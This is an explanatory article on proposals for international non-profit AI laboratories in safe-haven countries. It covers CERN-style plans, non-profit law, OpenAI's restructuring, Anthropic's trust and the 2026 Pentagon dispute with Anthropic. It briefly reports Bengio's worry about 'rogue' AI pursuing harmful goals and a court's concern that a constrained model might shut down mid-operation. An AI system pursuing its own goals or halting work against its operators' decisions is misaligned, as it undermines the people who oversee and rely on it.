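# Non-profit international foundations for AI development, and the case for and against safe-haven countries

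## What is proposed and where the idea came from

An international non-profit foundation for AI development would train advanced AI models without shareholders, draw its funders or members from several countries, and be based in a country whose government seemed unlikely to use it for national ends. Supporters often add that it should be secular, meaning that no religious tradition founds or directs it, and many of them also apply this to state ideologies. No such foundation trains frontier models today. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of the most capable systems, and the proposal is a reaction to that.

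The case for it rests on five claims:

1. Profit pressure distorts AI development. Developers who owe investors a return neglect some problems, hurry others and ration access by price.
2. The politics of the home country distort it too. A government can direct or restrict a developer on its own soil, a worry that the US orders against Anthropic in 2026 made concrete.
3. A suitable legal form removes the profit pressure.
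4. A suitable country removes the political pressure.
5. People can actually build such a body, and it would be good enough at AI to matter.

Later sections examine these claims in turn. It is possible to accept some without the others, and many people who accept the two complaints reject the proposed remedies. A charter can forbid dividends, but the organisation still has to pay for its computers. A country that resists pressure from Washington or Beijing still has its own government, which could put pressure on the laboratory itself. The last claim is also in tension with the two before it, because a more capable laboratory needs more money and attracts more interest from states.

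### What training a model involves

Engineers start with a design for a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. They run huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network on specialised chips, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training then makes the raw model useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The developer then deploys the model, running many copies to serve users.

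*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute"), along with the skilled staff who bring them together. A frontier model is at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the standard keeps rising. Building one takes a great deal of all four inputs. Large projects often need thousands of chips working as a single system in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

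Some of the inputs are much easier to move between countries than others, which matters a lot for a foundation that hopes to choose where it is based. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of suppliers, and as Sastry and colleagues point out, it is far easier to keep someone from getting hardware than data, algorithms or a trained model. A foundation could register in a new country within weeks, but moving its data centre would take much longer. The data centre would also still need chips that other governments can withhold through export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

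### Foundations, treaty organisations and havens

A non-profit may earn a surplus, even a large one, but may not pay it out to owners or managers. A foundation is a stricter form. It is a legal person made up of assets dedicated to a stated purpose, and it has a board but no owners or members, so there are no shares to sell. The board still has to raise funds, and funders may gain influence that appears nowhere in the statutes. This can end in what political scientists call capture, when a funder, a government or a group of insiders comes to steer an institution for its own ends.

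States can also create a body by treaty. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded in 1954. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, each member state sends two delegates to CERN's governing council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, and has one vote. The founding convention gives CERN the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which in Chatham House's view leave it better protected from political pressure than even a national laboratory can be. A treaty organisation normally also signs a host-state agreement, in which the country where it sits grants it legal privileges, commonly including exemption from tax and from searches by local police.

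A private foundation is subject to the ordinary law of one country, so it has to choose that country well. A treaty organisation is exempt from much of the local law, but governments sit on its board. For example, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House reasonably counts this as a safeguard against the conduct of individual states, but it also means that members' foreign policy affects the laboratory.

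A safe haven, in this debate, is a country that an organisation chooses as its base because it expects the law and politics there to protect it from outside pressure. A regulatory haven is a country it chooses because the rules are lax. The motives are nearly opposite, but the moves can look the same from outside, because a developer avoiding expropriation and one avoiding safety law may both relocate and say they want independence. Neither term has much to do with a legal "safe harbour", a clause that shields people from liability as long as they keep to stated conditions. AI researchers have asked for such a clause so that companies cannot sue them, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith.

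### From a "CERN for AI" to a network of laboratories

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus brought the phrase "CERN for AI" into use. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says he first used it publicly at the AI for Good summit in that city in 2017. He made the argument at more length that July in a *New York Times* op-ed, which is excerpted in the blog post *Gary Marx* (the post misspells his name). He wrote that university labs were too small, because a machine that could really read would need advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, each a lifetime's work for a single lab. Corporate labs, he argued, had the resources, but the pressure of quarterly reports pushed them towards narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied physicists for having thousands of scientists and billions in funding, and for sharing their results with the world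 instead of keeping them inside one country or corporation.

The blogger who posted the excerpt replied that Google, Apple and Facebook would never give up their own interest in the technology, and that one or more such companies would probably make major breakthroughs within ten to fifteen years. Industry made them sooner. Marcus's version of the complaint about profit was therefore a poor forecast, since commercial money did not keep companies away from the big problems. A weaker version survives in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, from October 2023, where Marcus recalled that in 2017 he had been thinking mainly of medicine, and of problems too complex for individual labs and not lucrative enough for large companies. He thought such problems still existed and now counted safety research among them.

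The question of where to locate such a laboratory came up in a discussion of a different worry, that OpenAI might make AI more dangerous. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI as a non-profit, partly so that no single company would control the most powerful AI. On LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, the post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objected that a second strong laboratory made an arms race with DeepMind, then the leader, more likely, and that publishing research helped developers who might care less about safety. Some readers thought the non-profit form was right but the location was wrong, because OpenAI remained under US law in a small region of California. Canada had strong research groups in Montreal and Toronto but depended heavily on the United States. Sweden, Japan and Australia seemed more promising because they were stable, prosperous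 democracies. Another suggestion was to make the head office a figurehead and spread the work over semi-independent branches, so that the organisation could survive if one of them were seized. The participants conceded that they had neither the money nor the foreign-policy expertise to take the idea further. The exchange is weak evidence, but it outlines the whole argument for a haven and the objection that another laboratory speeds up the race.

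Fischer and Wenger (2019), two researchers at ETH Zurich, turned the idea into a policy proposal. They were concerned that a few large companies had concentrated the talent, data and computing power, and that states had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource and shield it from rivals. They feared that a race between a few big actors would push immature systems into use and cause accidents. They proposed a politically neutral hub for basic research that would also study the risks of AI, help to develop norms and train students. Membership would be open to all states, though they expected a "coalition of the willing" to start it. They insisted that the founders come from more than one region so that the hub would not look like one bloc's bid for advantage. Members would pay according to their means, partly in kind, and share the results. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the hub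 could be autonomous but report regularly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

They proposed Switzerland as the host, citing its neutrality and stability, its place outside the European Union, its UN offices, and its past insistence that CERN do only civilian research. These reasons suggest that other states would trust Switzerland, but they are weaker evidence that it could resist pressure from a large power, as a safe haven must.

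A very small version, Lab42, did open in Davos, in the Swiss Alps, in July 2022. It had about a dozen researchers and relied on donations. In Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, the town's mayor called for a third pole of AI research, neither a corporation nor a state-owned enterprise, with a "neutral, independent and humanistic approach". Lab42's donors included Swiss cantons, the municipality, the bank UBS and private backers whose names the founder would not disclose. This secrecy weakens the claim to neutrality, because outsiders cannot check whether the unnamed backers have captured the lab. Fischer, whom Swissinfo also interviewed, still thought Switzerland was a credible host but said that cooperation on AI was getting harder, citing the new US export controls on chips for China.

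ChatGPT changed the audience for these ideas, and several proposals appeared within months in 2023. In April, Marcus and Anka Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI to find governance and technical solutions rather than compete with AI companies. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff, described four possible institutions, two of which would do technical work.

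The first, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would be an international public-private partnership that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it to societies the market serves badly. They modelled it on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which suggests it would bargain with companies more than replace them. They also speculated that a technologically strong neutral coalition could calm a race between states, since each state would lose less by falling behind. They acknowledged that poor infrastructure and education may block the benefits even where access is free, and that a body that distributes powerful general-purpose models may distribute dangerous ones. The second, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on making AI reliable. It would depend on the companies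 for that access, and it might draw safety researchers away from colleagues who are building the systems.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who later founded the non-profit laboratory LawZero, stated the two complaints most fully in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He proposed a network of independent non-profit labs with the single mission of defending humanity against "rogue" AI systems that pursue harmful goals. The labs should be non-profit, he argued, because investors expect rising revenues and safety can conflict with that. For example, an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. The labs should also be non-governmental, because a state that pays for the work may want to use it for military or economic dominance, or against its opponents at home. Governments would still provide most of the money, but they would negotiate the funding jointly,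 under rules that forbid the labs to seek dominance for anyone.

Unlike Fischer and Wenger, who looked for one trustworthy country, Bengio wanted labs in many democracies, so that if one country fell to authoritarian rule or accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others would have comparable systems to counter it. He also wanted much of the research kept secret, whereas Marcus and the Swiss proposal had emphasized openness. His labs were to be independent of every government while working closely with the member countries' national-security agencies, an arrangement that would be hard to write rules for.

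### Four aims under one label

"CERN for AI" now covers projects with little in common. GCSP lists as open questions whether such a project should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do fundamental research, and whether it should work in one facility or through a network. The term is used loosely partly for political reasons. Hoos and Irgens complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission has applied CERN's name to supercomputers and research grants that lack what made CERN work, notably a binding treaty, purely public funding and a single site.

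The proposals are easier to sort by what the organisation is supposed to produce, as the table does for those from 2017 to 2023.

| Proposal | Main aim | Who would run it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2017 | Basic research | An international laboratory like CERN | Not specified |
| Fischer and Wenger | Basic research, including on risks | Member states, with a link to the UN | Switzerland |
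| Lab42, in Swissinfo | Basic research | A donor-funded laboratory | Davos |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, in Ho and colleagues | Public access to advanced models | A public-private partnership | Not specified |
| AI Safety Project, in Ho and colleagues | Safety research | Governments, companies and civil society | Not specified |
| Bengio | Safety research and defensive AI | Non-profit labs under a multilateral umbrella | Many democracies |

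Building a frontier model became a prominent aim later. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian development effort, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could reach the frontier. Other authors use the term "middle powers" for such countries, which have significant AI talent and money but too little of either to match the United States or China on their own.

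A project's aim affects how close to the frontier it must work and how likely a government is to want control of it. A basic-research hub can do useful work well behind the frontier, and no government has much reason to seize it. A public model has to be good enough that people prefer it to a commercial one, at least for some purposes. Safety researchers need to study the strongest systems, so they must either build them or get the companies' permission. A frontier project has to match the companies' spending, and it would produce an asset valuable enough that it could tempt the host country to break its promises.

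Few proposals combine every feature of the full argument. Fischer and Wenger propose a neutral host and international membership, but states would govern their hub and it would do basic research. Bengio proposes non-profit labs and an international structure, but rejects a single haven on principle. Lab42 was based in the Alps and had donors, but only a dozen staff. The public-private partnerships that Ho and colleagues describe would bring commercial interests back in. None of these writers makes secularity a founding condition, though several ask for neutrality or for the common good of humanity. The secular, non-profit, international laboratory in a safe haven therefore combines parts of other people's plans, and the success of a physics laboratory, a vaccine fund or a donor-funded institute supports only the part that it resembles.

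## Whether a non-profit form keeps profit pressure out

A non-profit's legal form has four features: a ban on paying out surplus, a binding purpose, a lock on assets, and a public official who can enforce the other three. An organisation can lose one and keep the others.

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined non-profits by a ban on distributing profits to directors, officers or members, so any surplus has to go to the organisation's purpose. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, still calls his account the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. Hansmann argued that they solve a problem he called "contract failure". A donor who pays for food relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrived, so an owner could deliver less and keep the difference. Managers who are barred from keeping it have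 less reason to cheat. On this theory, an AI laboratory looks like a good candidate for the non-profit form, since its customers cannot check how thoroughly it tested a model before release.

The same article argues instead that non-profits succeed because of their purpose, an account summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025). Universities remain largely non-profit even though students can now compare them through rankings, while most dental practices seek profit even though patients know far less than the dentist. If Hansmann is right, the ban itself restrains a laboratory's managers. But if purpose matters more, a laboratory could keep the ban in its charter and still drift from its purpose once its staff came to care more about something else.

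Either way, the ban covers only payouts of profit. A non-profit can still charge high prices, borrow money and pay market salaries. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, describes the ban as removing the profit motive, so that the organisation follows a mission instead. The second device, the binding purpose, is supposed to make that mission a legal duty, but its strength depends on the wording. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A director could cite that purpose to justify either withholding a model or selling it as widely as possible.

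The asset lock keeps the organisation's assets dedicated to its purpose. If a charity sells its business or turns it into a company, it must receive fair value. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981), Hansmann also argued that nonprofits should face a stricter rule than business corporations against self-dealing, in which insiders trade with the organisation on terms that suit them.

Someone has to enforce all this, and a charity's beneficiaries are usually too scattered to sue. In Delaware, where many US organisations incorporate, the state attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A Swiss foundation answers to a public supervisory authority instead.

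### Where the pressure gets back in

A non-profit has no shares to sell, so it grows through gifts, loans and its own surplus. Hansmann (1980), in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, justified the sector's tax exemption as compensation for this difficulty in raising capital. Most charities can operate despite the difficulty, but a laboratory that has to buy the chips for a frontier model before it has anything to sell probably cannot, unless a government or a very rich donor pays.

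A non-profit can still come under profit pressure, because the law lets it own a commercial subsidiary that sells shares. The subsidiary can also pay staff in shares, as rival laboratories do and a non-profit alone cannot. The parent still distributes no profits, but the subsidiary's investors and employees gain when it earns more. A computing supplier can have influence without owning any of the laboratory, because a laboratory that loses its data centres has to stop work. OpenAI tried all of these arrangements in turn, which makes it the most informative case available.

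### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-profit, and its backers announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million of this. All four protections held during these years. But the founders concluded that training competitive models would take billions of dollars, more than donors would give.

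In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors could receive at most a fixed multiple of their investment, set at 100 for the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Employees also received stakes. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power.

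OpenAI relaxed the ban on distributing profits at this step because it needed capital. The cap on returns softened the change less than its name suggests. A limit of 100 times the original investment binds only if a company becomes enormously valuable, and until then investors have the usual reasons to want growth. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also agreed to let the limit rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would multiply it about sixfold in a decade.

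On 17 November 2023 the board used its main power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote and could not stop the decision. Within days, however, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left.

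Every legal protection stayed in place that week, but the board could not use its powers because the staff and the computing supplier together could have rebuilt the laboratory elsewhere. Money was not the only reason. The directors barely explained themselves, many employees were loyal to Altman, and the stated complaint was about honesty. A board with a clear safety case and a prepared successor might have won. Still, anyone designing a foundation has to assume that its staff, who are its most valuable asset, can leave.

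Investors then began to attach conditions to their money. Those in the October 2024 funding round could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The company's first plan would have largely satisfied them by ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, opened another. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then it had announced that the non-profit would stay in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

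The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, a stake worth around $130 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

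The deal weakened the asset lock. The foundation exchanged its claim to everything above the caps for an ordinary minority stake, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help it judge the deal, and California made its consent conditional on financial terms that were fair to the non-profit. Whether the terms were fair depends on how much one thinks OpenAI could earn. The old claim was worth little at ordinary valuations, but OpenAI's founders created the cap in case AGI produced almost unlimited wealth. If it does, the foundation will have given up most of that wealth.

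The officials obtained more on control. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the two. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

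These are serious powers, but the same agreement shows how they could lapse:

- The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, and its own board may decide to give them up.
- Within a year, the agreement requires only two foundation directors, including the safety chair, who do not also sit on the company's board. All the others may supervise themselves.
- Before the foundation consents to a change of control or of mission, it owes the attorney general 21 days' notice. The agreement itself gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court.

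The notice rule also covers moving either headquarters out of California, so a non-profit in OpenAI's position would have to tell the official who supervises it before leaving for a safe haven. That official also has the state's economy to consider. The agreement's preamble mentions thousands of jobs, over a billion dollars a year in economic impact and future tax revenue for the state. An official who wants the company to stay and grow may be reluctant to press it hard.

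Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the non-profit's attempt to do so in November 2023, but that attempt failed, and his point holds for the years since.

OpenAI still depended on its suppliers under the new structure. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing but secured a contract to sell it a further $250 billion of cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon supplied $50 billion of this and the chipmaker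 Nvidia $30 billion, so about two thirds of the money came from companies that sell computing to AI laboratories.

A trial in 2026 did not settle whether all this was lawful. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the charitable mission. He wanted both men removed and the for-profit business dismantled, and Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into the foundation. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had missed the deadline for suing, which Fortune (2026) reported was three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day. Fortune also reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) carried the complaint that they "never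 reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer".

The verdict therefore does not vindicate the restructuring. The case still bears on enforcement, because nobody has yet made a court decide what a charity for "all of humanity" owes to anyone. Two officials with authority to sue had settled seven months before the verdict, and a rich donor with a grievance, who by then ran a competing AI company, sued after the deadline.

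### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation and has never been a non-profit. It tries to have directors who do not answer to investors, as a non-profit does, without the ban on distributing profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than the corporate form because the form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance.

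The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills part of that gap. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and three later. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the mature version, in which the trust holds a single "Class T" share that carries no right to profits and elects and removes a majority of the board.

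A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a second single share, "Class F". This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and new share issues cannot dilute it. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors split the other 49.9 per cent of the votes. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold non-voting shares.

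Outside shareholders cannot vote the board out, so in this respect the structure protects the mission better than an ordinary listing would. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused such an offer.

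The trust's independence from the founders is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Under the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can stop one directly.

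Before the share sale, a vacancy left the trust without a working majority for about five months. The trust was entitled to four of seven board seats, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty on 7 October. As loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the casting vote. The trust could therefore have lost a contested vote. The same post complained that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, repeated the complaint days before the filing.

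The trust has one advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which is that it owns no claim on profits and so loses no money if a product is delayed. The foundation's wealth and future grants rise and fall with the share price. Anthropic's founders and employees do have claims on profits, although each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Anthropic also needs revenue to meet computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, and it raised $81.3 billion from the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A trust can keep shareholders from dictating to the board, but it cannot reduce those computing bills. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

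### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled businesses in northern Europe for much longer. These arrangements differ in how they separate financial rights from voting rights, and the two AI companies fit well among them.

| Company | Controlling body | Its share of the equity | How it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss | Carl Zeiss Foundation | All of it | Sole shareholder |
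| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About 77% of votes |
| Bosch | A trust company, separate from the charity | Almost none; the charity has about 94% | About 93% of votes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% in October 2025 | Appoints and removes the whole board |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a board majority |

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned firms since the 1990s. Denmark suits this research because it has good company registers and more than a thousand foundations that run or own businesses. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen compared foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned firms among the 300 largest Danish companies and found that the foundation-owned firms did no worse. Thomsen and Rose (2004) also found no worse performance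 under foundation ownership among companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, as measured by risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits and market value. Economists had reason to expect poor results, since a foundation has no owner who grows richer when the firm does well.

The later study *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations kept their holdings longer than other owners, and that their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters often cite an estimate from Thomsen's group that a foundation-owned company has a 60 per cent chance of lasting forty years, compared with 10 per cent for other companies.

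Some of that gap probably comes from selection, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already sound. These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of foundation ownership from the initial quality of the company. The evidence that foundation ownership does not ruin performance is stronger than the evidence that it helps companies survive.

A company's survival also doesn't show that it behaves well. Bosch supplied engine-control software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, and it paid a €90 million fine in 2019 for failing to supervise its staff. US senators criticized Novo Nordisk in 2024 for charging Americans many times the German price for its diabetes drug Ozempic. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting control to make the company compete harder, pushing out the chairman and most of the independent directors because it thought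 the company had responded too slowly to a changing market.

Whether this record applies to AI depends mostly on when a company needs the money. Carl Zeiss and Bosch were profitable manufacturers before foundations took them over, and could then fund growth from earnings. Novo Nordisk is a partial exception, because one of its two predecessors began in the 1920s as a non-profit insulin laboratory. But insulin had already been discovered, patients urgently needed it, and making it took little capital. A frontier AI laboratory has to spend billions before it knows whether its model will sell, and then spend more on the next one. The low debt and slow change that Thomsen's group found would be a handicap there. The Danish evidence supports giving a foundation control of an AI company that is already profitable, but offers little support for doing so when the company still has to raise its first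 ten billion dollars.

### The case for profit

Some critics doubt that profit pressure should be kept out at all. An owner who receives whatever is left after costs has a reason to look for waste, and a non-profit has no such owner. Hansmann accepted this as a drawback of the ban on distributing profits, justified only where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. Revenue also helps show whether a model is useful, because people who pay for it probably find it so, whereas a grant-funded laboratory can go for years without finding out. The prospect of profit also attracts capital. OpenAI raised more than nine hundred times as much in its March 2026 round alone as its non-profit had received in donations.

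The argument from capital is very hard to answer for a laboratory that wants to reach the frontier. The argument from discipline is weaker than it looks, because owners watch the costs that fall on the company. If a hurried release harms people who are neither customers nor shareholders, the firm may never pay for it, and vigilant owners will then push for the hurried release. Bengio and others who want non-profit laboratories are worried about these harms to outsiders.

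Novo Nordisk and Bosch suggest that the discipline need not come from owners. Both have to win customers and satisfy lenders like any other company, and that seems to have kept them efficient. A laboratory funded entirely by grants would lose this check. Selling its models would preserve it, but the laboratory would then face the same competition as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same temptation to release models early.

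## What a home government can do to an AI developer

A developer with no investors would still be subject to its home government. In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic by ending its purchases from the company, telling military contractors to stop dealing with it, and restricting the export of its two newest models, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees. A non-profit would have been no safer, because the laws that officials relied on make no exception for charities.

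### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

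In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

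Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. The second is more worrying for anyone designing a foundation. A laboratory can survive losing a customer, but a government that compels it to supply a model has overridden its charter. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The company received the formal designation on 4 March.

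The Pentagon had reasons a fair-minded official could hold. Commanders answer to an elected government, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that the military would be relying on a "black box" whose maker could change its behaviour. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

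Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made the same case after Anthropic won in Lin's court. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the judge had discounted the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does much less to explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sold boots to the army should have to stop too.

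### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review its use.

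The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the orders by Trump and Hegseth and the designation under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during an active conflict. As a result, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

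Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. Much of her reasoning concerned timing. The Pentagon's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The government had also dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, leaving only the concern that the company might tamper with a future version.

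This worry persuaded the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use a model "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

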